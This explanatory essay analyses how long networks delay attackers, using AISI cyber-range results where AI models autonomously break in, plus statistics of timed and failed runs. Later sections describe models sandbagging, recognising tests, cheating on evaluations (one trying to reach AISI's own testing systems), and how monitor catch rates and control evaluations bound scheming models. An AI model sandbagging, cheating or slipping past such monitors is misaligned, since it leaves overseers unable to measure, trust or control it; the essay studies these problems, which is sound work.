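The researchers found no readily available data on real attack times to check their estimates against. Intruders often linger in a network before they act, which makes the times hard to reconstruct. The researchers instead compared their ranking of six attacks on power grids with an earlier ranking by how often each attack succeeds. The two agree only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.43, which could easily be chance with six items. The earlier ranking also came from a model, so even perfect agreement would have been weak evidence. The method covers only attacks on weaknesses listed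 in databases, so it excludes password guessing and tricking staff.

People still use the formula despite this. ThreatCompute's *TTC Calculation Details*, the documentation of a current software tool, combines the same three terms.

### Are the figures good enough for comparing two designs?

Defenders of these estimates usually say they should not be read as literal hours. Leversage and Byres propose theirs as a comparative metric that managers can use to see where spending adds the most delay. McQueen and colleagues say their times are unvalidated but can help weigh the value of a repair against its cost.

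If every constant in the model is twice as long as it should be, the expert's times of 2.9 and 3.8 days are both wrong, but the second is still 31% longer than the first. An owner choosing between two repairs mainly needs the ranking. Working through the graph also shows that 86% fewer weaknesses doesn't mean 86% less risk. I expect a rough model like this to work better than counting weaknesses, which many owners would otherwise do.

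The ranking holds only if the errors are the same throughout, and a more capable attacker doesn't change all the constants equally. If the expert had ten times as many ready exploits, the repairs that took the machine from 19 weaknesses to 11 would add 2.5% to the estimated time instead of 31%. If the attacker instead had the expert's original stock of exploits but could write a new one in 0.58 days rather than 5.8, with t1 still at one day, the formula would give 0.83 days before the repairs and 0.75 after them, making the repaired machine look weaker. This is an artefact of the formula, which assumes that every attacker uses a ready exploit even when writing a new one would be quicker. A real attacker would take the quicker option and need 0.58 days in both cases, so the eight repairs would have added no delay.

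Boyer and McQueen, who helped develop the formula, soon gave up on it as a measure of risk. In *Ideal Based Cyber Security Technical Metrics for Control Systems* (2007), they write that the method needs simplifying assumptions that are "not valid in general". They considered a credible risk estimate infeasible for real control systems, because the systems are very complex and the adversary is intelligent and unpredictable. They proposed simpler measurements instead, including the number of days a cracking program needs to recover the weakest password on the system. The owner measures this by running the program, and a faster computer will give a shorter time.

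## How long do AI models take to break into a test network?

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to break into the hardest test network the AI Security Institute (AISI) has built, as Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An OpenAI model released about four months earlier never broke in. These results come from attacks that AISI ran and recorded, so they don't depend on guessed constants as the formulas do.

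For each of its cyber ranges, AISI decides in advance what counts as a break-in, puts the model on a computer that can already reach the network, and gives it an objective. The model must plan the attack, carry out many steps and recover from its mistakes without human help. The test leaves out the time an attacker would need to get that initial connection to the network.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

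The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI built a 32-step attack route into it, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and a model has to complete all 32 steps to solve the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

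The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. AISI expects that Mythos Preview would have done even better with a larger budget.

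AISI gives these results in steps and tokens, but P in Schwartau's inequality is a time, so the results can't be used there directly. Even in tokens, the typical delay is uncertain because seven of the ten attempts were censored runs. If those seven used their whole budget, the median is above 100 million tokens, and dividing the tokens from all ten attempts by the three successes, as in the mean time to breach, gives a mean of between 230 and 330 million. This mean is only a rough estimate because it assumes a constant hazard rate, whereas a model can't reach the end of the route until it has done the other 31 steps.

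Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview solved the range in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in three of ten. A rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions with nine successes between them in twenty attempts would differ by three or more successes in over a third of cases.

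AISI's publications give different estimates of how long a human expert would need. The evaluation of Mythos Preview gives 20 hours, while *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the range, gives 14. The larger estimate is 43% above the smaller, so any claim about how many times faster a model is than a person on this network is subject to the same uncertainty.

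The same paper shows why the number of completed steps is a poor measure of delay. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, more than two thirds, but those steps account for roughly six of the 14 expert hours, less than half. An expert would therefore average about 16 minutes per step on the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes per step on the last ten.

Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The best models in the paper, which covers releases up to February 2026, completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Mythos Preview didn't finish the range either, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure is little evidence of how well the industrial part would have resisted attack. The newer checkpoint solved the whole range in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of improvement than its results on The Last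 Ones.

Other industrial networks may delay an attacker for far less time. The consulting firm Booz Allen let AI models attack equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They reached an industrial control network just over 16 minutes after getting through the outer defences. That time covers only one part of an attack, on a different network from AISI's, so it can't be used as the missing time for Cooling Tower.

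### Zero Energy: the same network against three models

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, because evaluators can learn little about the best models from a range those models solve easily. The American security company SpecterOps helped with the work, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically protects individual machines.

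AISI planted no route into the Zero Energy network, so nobody could be sure one existed, and the measured time includes the search for it. The designers of The Last Ones knew that a route existed and roughly how much work it involved. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as testing whether models can find and exploit a path on their own, so the time they took is a by-product of the test.

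The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section. They started with network access but no login credentials, and AISI gave them only the objective. AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | none | none |
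| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) uses this time, but the median is almost three times as long. Some news coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those months building the test. Measuring how much faster the models are than people would require timing human experts on the same network.

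An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. This censors the run, but leaving it out probably has little effect on the median, since the fault was unrelated to how the attack was going. Longer runs are a little more likely to be interrupted by a fault, so the true median may be slightly above 42.6 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and these censored runs are harder to use. Without each run's length and token limit, the failures could mean that the model needed one more hour or that it would never have got in. If AISI allowed it as much time as GPT-6 Astra, the limit was at least 42.6 hours, because half of GPT-6 Astra's successes took that long or longer. According to Thesis9, AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

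Results from another tester make it unlikely that GPT-5.6 Sol was simply a poor attacker. Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, tested it and GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, also without planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. On a set of simpler network attack simulations, the two averaged 94% and 100%. A range made of tasks like those would barely have separated the models, whereas Zero Energy separated them completely, so the measured gap between two attackers depends heavily on the barrier.

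Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets, and neither model solved a challenge in the most difficult group. Zero Energy is also hardened, in that its designers followed many standard defensive practices. "Hardened" evidently covers barriers of very different strength, and the 42.6 hours measures only one of them.

The Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This also affects whether a measured delay can be used to estimate how long a stronger attacker would take. A constant factor might relate GPT-5.6 Sol's time to GPT-6 Astra's if Sol did the same things more slowly, but not if it never did them.

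McQueen and colleagues' formula would have been badly wrong here. It gives 21 days for a single machine without known weaknesses, for an expert and for anyone better. GPT-6.2 Astra's median for the whole attack is about one thirty-third of that. (The comparison is loose, because having no planted route is not the same as having no known weaknesses, and a route can also come from the way somebody set up the network.)

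### Is the hazard rate constant?

The twelve successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra allow a small check on the exponential model. With a median of 15.4 hours, a constant hazard rate would be 0.045 per hour. The fastest of twelve runs would then take 1.9 hours on average, and the chance that all twelve would last at least 5 hours 18 minutes is

e^(−12 × 0.045 × 5.3) ≈ 0.06.

The fastest run came later than the exponential model predicts, but with odds of about one in 17, this is only weak evidence. The hazard rate would plausibly be close to zero at first, because even an AI model that makes no mistakes has to explore the network and complete several stages before it can reach the research section. This makes the attack more like drilling through a safe than guessing a password. The full list of twelve times would allow a better test than the median and the fastest run alone.

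If the hint is right, the exponential model overstates the risk of a break-in during the first hours. Using the median alone, it predicts that about 13% of runs succeed within three hours, but none of the twelve did.

### How the test conditions affect the measured time

Zorz and Thesis9 list many ways Zero Energy differs from a company's real network. Some lengthen the measured time and others shorten it, and for some of those below, which effect they have is a matter of judgement.

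| Condition in the test | Measured time compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| The model's cyber safeguards were off | Too short for an attacker who has only the public version |
| Nobody watched the network or responded | Too short, if a real attacker would have to be careful |
| A setup error gave extra internal access | Too short |
| One built-in Windows protection was off | Too short, if it would have blocked part of the attack |
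| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Too short for a fully updated network |
| The goal was narrow | Too short for an attacker who also has to steal or damage something |
| The model had no internet access | Too long |
| The model had no human help | Too long |
| The network was small, without cloud services or real users | Could be either |

The effect of the safeguards depends on who the attacker is. Someone using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would meet refusals and filters, and might need much longer or give up. OpenAI also offers a more permissive version to approved security users, whom it monitors. The 15.4 hours would need no correction for safeguards if a thief had stolen the model and removed them. The same is true if the model itself were trying to cause harm, since it would not refuse its own plan.

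Testing without defenders is reasonable if the aim is to measure P, because D and R cover the defenders' work. But defenders also change how an attacker behaves. A model that has to stay unnoticed may work more slowly and avoid the quickest route, which would lengthen both P and D. Zero Energy can't show how large this effect is. Irregular's tests give a hint about D. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but about equally good at evasion, where their average success rates were 52% and 51%. Perhaps P is falling faster than D is rising, though two models are too few to establish that.

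The setup error is a more serious problem for the measurement. AISI meant the models to start outside the network and compromise the outward-facing machines first. Instead, the models could reach protected internal services from the start, like an intruder who already had a foothold, though they had no login credentials. The times therefore leave out some or all of the delay from the outer layer, and nobody knows whether that is twenty minutes or several days. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test one starting point outside the network and another inside. If the two sets of runs are otherwise alike, the difference between their average times will be an estimate of the delay the outer layer adds.

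A small network like Zero Energy takes less time to explore than a large one, but has fewer machines that might be misconfigured. Unlike most companies, Zero Energy has no neglected old systems and no employees for an attacker to deceive, but it also lacks the cloud-based security tools that many companies use. An attacker might still break into a typical company sooner than into Zero Energy, even though the company is much larger.

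The errors run in both directions, so a real network of this quality could hold for more or less than 15.4 hours. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' ability. The measured time is therefore the longest that the network can be relied on to hold under the test conditions, and a better-equipped attacker using the same model might need less time.

### How long AISI expected the range to hold

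Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote on the day of the announcement, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The remark, quoted by Constantin, is about how long the range would remain useful as a test, not how long a single attack would take. AISI had hoped that new models would keep failing for some time, but two of them solved it the first time the institute used it.

A barrier can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other. A network that every new model could break into, but only after three weeks, would have no useful life as a pass-or-fail test but would still give its defenders three weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, had no recorded success against Zero Energy, but a model released in November took a median of 15.4 hours to break in. Zero Energy's designers are experts in this kind of testing and had advice from the country's cyber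 security agency, yet they misjudged how soon a model would get through. A company that bases its estimate of P on expert opinion has little reason to expect to do better.

### Hours, tokens and dollars

Defenders need to know the delay in hours because they measure their own detection and response times in hours. An AI model's working time is nearly the same as elapsed time, so the conversions needed for the Chalmers students' hours are mostly unnecessary. For example, a model that starts at 5 p.m. and needs 15.4 hours finishes by 8:30 the next morning.

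Hours are an imperfect measure because they depend on the computers running the model as well as on the model. If a provider installs chips that generate text twice as fast, the same attack takes less time, even though neither the attacker's skill nor the barrier has changed. The time would fall by less than half if the model spends part of the run waiting for the attacked machines to respond.

Counting tokens avoids this problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and a faster chip would not change that number. Token counts are reasonable for comparing one model's runs on different networks, but they are less reliable for comparing models, because companies divide text into tokens differently and one model may do much more with a token than another. Mythos Preview failed to solve The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts with 100 million tokens each, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically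 solved a much better defended network with fewer. The count also includes text that a model rereads, so it can rise without any progress in the attack.

The dollar cost of an attack shows who could afford it, and $168 would stop hardly anybody. But prices are partly a business decision, so if a company halved its prices, the same attack would look half as hard. To keep prices from affecting its comparison of two models, Irregular assumed the same price per token for both, which in effect makes it a comparison of tokens. Someone who runs a stolen model on their own computers would pay a different amount.

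In AISI's results, cost is nearly proportional to time, so it adds almost no information. GPT-6 Astra's medians are about $10 per hour and GPT-6.2 Astra's about $11, and the fastest run cost a little over $9 per hour. These rates no longer apply when an attacker runs several copies of a model at once, because each copy adds to the hourly cost. AISI must have run several copies at once itself, because it tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and twelve runs with that median and that fastest time add up to at least 124 hours, while four days have only 96.

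Suppose an attacker starts twelve copies against a network like Zero Energy and stops them all as soon as one gets in. If they perform as the twelve test runs did, the attack succeeds after 5.3 hours, about a third of the median time for a single run against the same barrier. At $10 per hour for each copy, it costs about $640, nearly four times the median for a single run. Copies of a model can each make a separate attempt, whereas human burglars get in each other's way around one safe. The copies may still interfere with each other if they attack the same machines, and twelve simultaneous intruders would probably be easier to notice than one.

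A figure for P against an AI model should therefore include the number of copies, just as a British door rating includes the number of attackers. The median of 15.4 hours is the natural choice for one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra on this network, but 5.3 hours is closer for an attacker with $640, and a larger budget might reduce it further. P can't fall below the time a copy that makes no mistakes would need on the quickest route, and twelve runs are too few to show how long that is.

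## What does a timed success or failure prove?

If an attacker gets through a barrier in T hours, the barrier's protection time against that attacker is at most about T. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because it gives only a minimum protection time, and only for the attacker and effort tested.

Lardieri and colleagues likewise say that a break-in during a penetration test confirms that a weakness exists, but that no amount of testing shows that none is left.

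### Which other attackers a result applies to

A successful break-in also sets an upper limit on how long the barrier will delay a more capable attacker, as long as the barrier hasn't changed. If a burglar opens a safe in 20 minutes, another burglar who can do everything the first one did, at least as fast, needs at most 20 minutes. A failed attempt is informative only about attackers who are no more capable than the one tested. If one of today's AI models breaks into a network in 15 hours, the test can therefore show that the network will delay a stronger model by at most 15 hours. If the model fails, the test can't show that the network will delay a stronger model at all.

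"At least as able" is a stricter condition than a higher average score. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so a newer model may be slower on a particular network. This makes little difference to the defender, because an attacker with access to both models can use the older one. The limit stops applying if the owner repairs the weakness or if attackers can no longer run the model that succeeded.

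One success shows that T hours can be enough, but it takes repeated successes to show that they usually are. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy succeeded. If each run had less than about a 78% chance of success, twelve successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

### Twelve failed runs

The same calculation works for failures. If each run has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that 12 independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^12. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.22, so after 12 failures we can say with 95% confidence that the success chance per run is below about 22%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

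Testers rarely do that many runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed five runs per model on each of 71 hacking tasks. If all five runs fail, the model's true chance of success could still be as high as 45%. To rule out lucky results, the paper counts a task as unlocked only if at least two runs succeed. A model with a true success chance of 30% would miss that standard slightly more than half the time, so a model that hasn't unlocked a task may still be able to do it.

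The 22% limit applies to runs of the same length as those in the test. Turning it into a time requires an assumption about the hazard rate. Suppose that each of the 12 runs lasted 48 hours (an invented figure), which makes 576 hours of attack without a success. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the chance of this is

e^(−576λ).

Setting it to 5% gives λ = 0.0052 per hour, so the mean time to compromise is at least 1/λ, or about 192 hours.

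Twelve two-day runs can support an estimate that the barrier holds for eight days on average only if the attacker is assumed to be no more likely to succeed in the 49th hour than in the first. Nobody observed anything after the second day. If the attacker needs 50 hours to learn how the network works and then gets in within about an hour, the attacker fails in all 12 runs and the true mean is about 51 hours.

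Less extreme cases also bring the figure down. Reliability engineers often use the Weibull distribution, in which

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/θ)^k),

where θ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard rate changes. With k = 1 it is the exponential model, and with a higher k the hazard rate climbs. The same 12 failures then give these limits:

| k | When the time doubles, the hazard rate | Minimum mean time, at 95% confidence |
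|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays the same | 192 hours |
| 2 | doubles | 85 hours |
| 4 | rises 8-fold | 62 hours |
| 10 | rises 512-fold | 52 hours |

Without an assumption about the hazard rate, we know only that at least 78% of runs last longer than 48 hours. The mean is then at least 0.78 × 48, or 37 hours, which is less than the length of a single run.

There is some evidence that the hazard rate rises at first when AI models attack. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* uses a measure that Irregular proposed, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If cost is proportional to working time and the hazard rate is constant, the cost per success is the same wherever the testers set the cut-off. Otherwise, moving the cut-off later lowers the cost per success if the hazard rate at that point is above its average so far,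 and raises it if the hazard rate is below that average. On difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as they allowed longer runs.

This suggests a hazard rate that rises and later falls, much like the three phases that Jonsson and Olovsson described for their students. Pooling different challenges could explain the fall, as it could in Holm's incident records, but not the rise, because combining constant hazard rates can only produce a falling one. A failed run that ends while the rate is still rising is a poor basis for a figure like 192 hours.

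All these limits also assume the runs are independent. If a faulty tool spoils every run the same way, twelve failures provide about as much evidence as one.

### The fastest of n copies

When several copies of a model attack a barrier, the delay is the time the fastest copy takes to get through. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of getting in before the defenders respond. With 12 independent copies, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. With 50 copies, it is 92%.

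For a constant hazard rate the effect on the mean is simple. The chance that one copy is still outside at time t is e^(−λt), so the chance that all n are still outside is

(e^(−λt))^n = e^(−nλt).

This is again an exponential model, with a hazard rate of nλ and a mean of 1/(nλ), so the fastest copy takes, on average, the single-copy mean divided by n. A mean of 192 hours becomes 16 hours for 12 copies and just under two hours for 100. The expected total work doesn't change either, because 12 copies running for 16 hours do the same 192 hours of work as one.

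Real attacks can't speed up for ever. Suppose every copy needs d hours of exploring and other unavoidable steps before it has any chance of success, and has a constant hazard rate after that. The mean for the fastest copy is then

d + 1/(nλ).

With d at 5 hours and 1/λ at 10, one copy takes 15 hours on average, ten copies take 6, and a hundred take 5.1. The total work rises from 15 hours to 60 and then to 510, because every copy repeats the first five hours. Past a certain point, extra copies add a lot of work and save the attacker very little time.

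A rising hazard rate also makes extra copies less useful, because the copies tend to finish at about the same time. In the Weibull model, running n copies divides the mean time to the first success by n^(1/k), so with k = 2, twelve copies are only about 3.5 times as fast as one. Under the assumptions in the table, the minimum means for the fastest of 12 copies are 16, 25, 33 and 41 hours, which reverses the order for a single copy. Assuming a constant hazard rate is therefore optimistic for a defender who faces one attacker, but it is the most pessimistic of these four assumptions for one who faces twelve.

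Copies of one model are also less independent than twelve different people, because they have the same training and the same gaps in ability. If the only way in depends on a technique the model can't use, a thousand copies will all fail, and dividing the mean by n greatly overstates the threat. Copies that share what they find are not independent either, but dividing by n may understate the threat from them, since each can search a different part of the network and pass on the results.

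McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long run with splitting them across ten short ones. If the hazard rate per token were constant, the chance of success would be the same either way. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, ten short runs solved 72% of tasks and one long run solved 66%, with a total budget of 10 million tokens. The short runs did better only at the largest budgets, starting somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, presumably because each run has to do a certain amount of work before it can succeed. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten runs than with one.

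None of the tasks in that comparison were cyberattacks. If attacks follow the same pattern, stronger models will be more dangerous as single attackers, and extra copies will add less than the formula predicts.

### A failure with a small budget

Testers usually stop an AI model when it has used up its token budget, so a failure gives a minimum for the effort required, measured in tokens. That minimum can be very low. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of hacking tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens each. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 4.7 million tokens an hour, and at that pace the budget would last roughly half an hour.

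*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on AISI's two early ranges rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. At 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones. A 59% increase would bring that to 15.6, close to the 16 it averaged in AISI's later comparison.

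A failure is hard to interpret when progress grows logarithmically with effort. More effort would probably have helped, but the attacker might have needed an enormous amount to succeed. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining about six steps with every tenfold increase in tokens, it would need tens of billions of tokens to finish all 32. Claude Mythos Preview finished them with no more than 100 million. A more capable model was therefore a much bigger threat to a defender than the old model with a larger token budget.

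Later data only partly support the claim that there is no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on the 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at a low level, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

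The success rate across many tasks can also rise smoothly with the token budget even if each task has a sharp threshold. AISI found that tasks that would take a skilled person longer also require more tokens, even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens. Each increase in the budget therefore lets models complete another group of tasks. Models completed about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

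Repeating a test doesn't help if every run is shorter than the threshold. If AISI had given Mythos Preview 1,000 runs of 10 million tokens each on The Last Ones, presumably all of them would have failed. The constant-hazard formula would then have given a mean of 3.3 billion tokens or more, at least ten times the estimate from the ten longer runs AISI actually did.

The budget affects other measures of ability in the same way. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert hours, that it completes at a stated success rate. For the best recent models at an 80% success rate, AISI estimates a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. (This is a measure of difficulty, so it doesn't mean that the model works for 14 hours.)

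AISI addresses this by testing at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and looking for a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. In its work with Irregular, AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. But at the average price, the 299 failures needed for a 1% limit would cost about $3,000 per task, or over $200,000 for a set of 71 tasks. AISI has also released a tool that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

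A plateau applies only to the way the model was run. McFadyen and colleagues used a simple scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. They also note that time limits or a cap on actions can make a curve look flat when the model could have gone further.

The reason a run stopped also matters. Statistical methods for censored runs usually assume that the cut-off is unrelated to how the attack was going. This is true of a fixed token budget or a random power cut. But in McFadyen and colleagues' tests outside cybersecurity, many runs ended because an automatic check detected that the model kept submitting the same answer. A run stopped for this reason was probably further from success than the average unfinished run, so treating the two alike would underestimate the time it still needed.

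### When the model doesn't show what it can do

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. If elicitation is poor, the measured time is too long, or a run that could have succeeded fails. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes AISI's review of 6,390 transcripts from its tests, which found refusals and faults in tool use. A refusal may be a good sign for the model's safeguards, but it is not evidence about the barrier. Someone who gets past the refusals or writes a better scaffold makes the same model a more capable attacker than it was in the test.

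Testers usually repeat the test with different prompts, tools and scaffolds and use the best result. AISI published a protocol for such experiments in 2025. Each improvement to the setup makes a failure more informative, but testers can't show that they have found the best setup, and attackers may keep looking for a better one for months after the test ends.

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, for example because it expects a strong result to lead to restrictions. The limits inferred from repeated failures are then worthless, because every run fails for the same reason and 299 failures are no more informative than one. AISI has used an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. If testers detected it, they would know to ignore the failures, but they still wouldn't know how long the model would have needed if it had tried.

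Sandbagging is easier if the model knows it is being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell. In an AISI experiment in April 2026, an AI agent worked out the name of the organisation testing it. Recognising a test could lengthen or shorten the measured time. The model might hold back, or it might attack more boldly because it believes nobody will be harmed. It might also persist longer, since a test usually has a solution and a real network may not.

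A successful break-in sets an upper limit on the time a model needs, and that limit holds even if elicitation was weak or the model was sandbagging. Although a model can fail on purpose, a success shows that it is able to break in. If it succeeded in 15 hours while holding back, it could have succeeded sooner, so "at most 15 hours" is still true.

### False successes

Cheating is a harder problem because it can make a test record a success that never happened. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. In one case, a misconfiguration had made the task impossible, and the model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems instead. If it had succeeded and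 nobody had noticed, AISI could have recorded a break-in time for a barrier that no attacker could get through.

How cheating attempts are counted can change a result greatly. METR (2026), a research non-profit that estimates time horizons, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate to be about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding these attempts did not solve the problem, because it left several of the most important long tasks with no data.

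AISI checks for cheating by reading transcripts and running an automated monitor over them. Asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable, because models didn't consistently admit to what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in its published capability evaluations. A success that passes this kind of review is good evidence, though cheating may become harder for reviewers to spot as models become more capable.

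A shortcut should count as a genuine attack if it would also work on the real network, even if the test's rules forbade it. If it exists only in the scoring software, the recorded time is meaningless. A tester could record such a run as unsuccessful up to the moment the cheating began. But a model may be more likely to cheat when its honest attempts have stalled, in which case the run was probably further from success than an ordinary run that stopped after the same amount of time.

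## Do AI control evaluations measure a delay?

AI control evaluations don't normally measure time. They measure the share of harmful attempts that get past the safeguards around a model, and how much those safeguards reduce the model's usefulness. To convert that share into a delay, we also need to know how often the model attempts harm and what happens after the safeguards catch it.

### What the catch rate covers

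*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to run an AI control evaluation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting, and scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. A blue team explains why its safeguards would stop a model that was trying to cause harm. The red team proposes an attack and a test of whether it works, and a judge decides whether both are fair and whether the harm would be serious. If the attack gets through, the blue team must improve the safeguards before the next round. The model can go into use when the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts.

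The catch rate, the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards stop or flag, is a convenient summary of such tests. A monitor can reach 100% by flagging everything, so the catch rate means little without the amount of human review required. Balesni and colleagues consider it impractical for people to review every action a model takes. Suppose a model takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor flags 1% of them by mistake. If each false alarm takes a reviewer 15 minutes, the false alarms require 25 hours of review a day. A less sensitive monitor would save time but let more attacks through.

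A published catch rate may cover only one stage of the safeguards. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines how AI companies monitor the models they use internally. Monitors check transcripts of the models' actions afterwards and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers. Companies test this process with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a model might take. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard some of the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic does not publish how often they reach a human reviewer.

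The difference could be large. If monitors flag 95% of attacks, 80% of those survive the filters and reviewers recognise 90% of what they see, the whole arrangement catches 68%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended this monitoring to most, but not all, other internal uses of its most advanced agents. If monitoring covered 90% of attacks, the share caught would fall from 68% to 62%. The calculations below assume that the whole arrangement catches 95%.

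### Adding attempts and consequences

Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into three factors: the chance that a model can scheme, the chance that it will if it can, and the chance that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. Control evaluations address the last factor. They assume that the model will try to cause such an outcome, because there is little agreement on how to show that it wouldn't, but any estimate of time depends on how often it tries.

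Suppose a model makes one harmful attempt a day, and the safeguards catch each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. If a catch has no consequence, the chance that they catch all of the first n attempts is

0.95^n.

The probability of no miss falls below one half at the fourteenth attempt, so at one attempt a day the median time to a first miss is about 14 days. Within 90 days a miss is 99% likely. This calculation uses the constant-hazard model again, with attempts in place of hours. With the same safeguards, the median would be less than a day and a half at ten attempts a day, and more than a year at one attempt a month.

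The 14-day estimate is also imprecise. If the 95% came from safeguards catching 95 of 100 test attacks, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%, which would put the median between 6 and 42 days.

Now suppose that the first catch ends the model's access for good. The model can then get through only if its first attempt succeeds, so the chance that it ever gets through is 5%, however long one waits. There is no median time to a first miss, since 19 times out of 20 a miss never happens. Averaging the times of the successful attempts would give one day, which would be very misleading because the safeguards usually hold for ever.

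Many companies would probably investigate and then restore access. If this takes 30 days and changes nothing about the model or the safeguards, attempts come every 31 days until one gets through. The fourteenth attempt then falls on day 404, so the median rises from two weeks to more than a year without any improvement in the monitor.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets a time limit differently, by judging safety over a deployment window, the period for which a model is in use. It gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. With a one-year window, one attempt a day and a catastrophe whenever the safeguards miss, they can miss only about three attempts in a million if catching one doesn't prevent later attempts. If the first catch ends access, they can miss one in a thousand. Supporting the one-in-a-thousand rate with 95% confidence would take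 about 3,000 test attacks without a miss, and supporting the lower rate would take more than a million.

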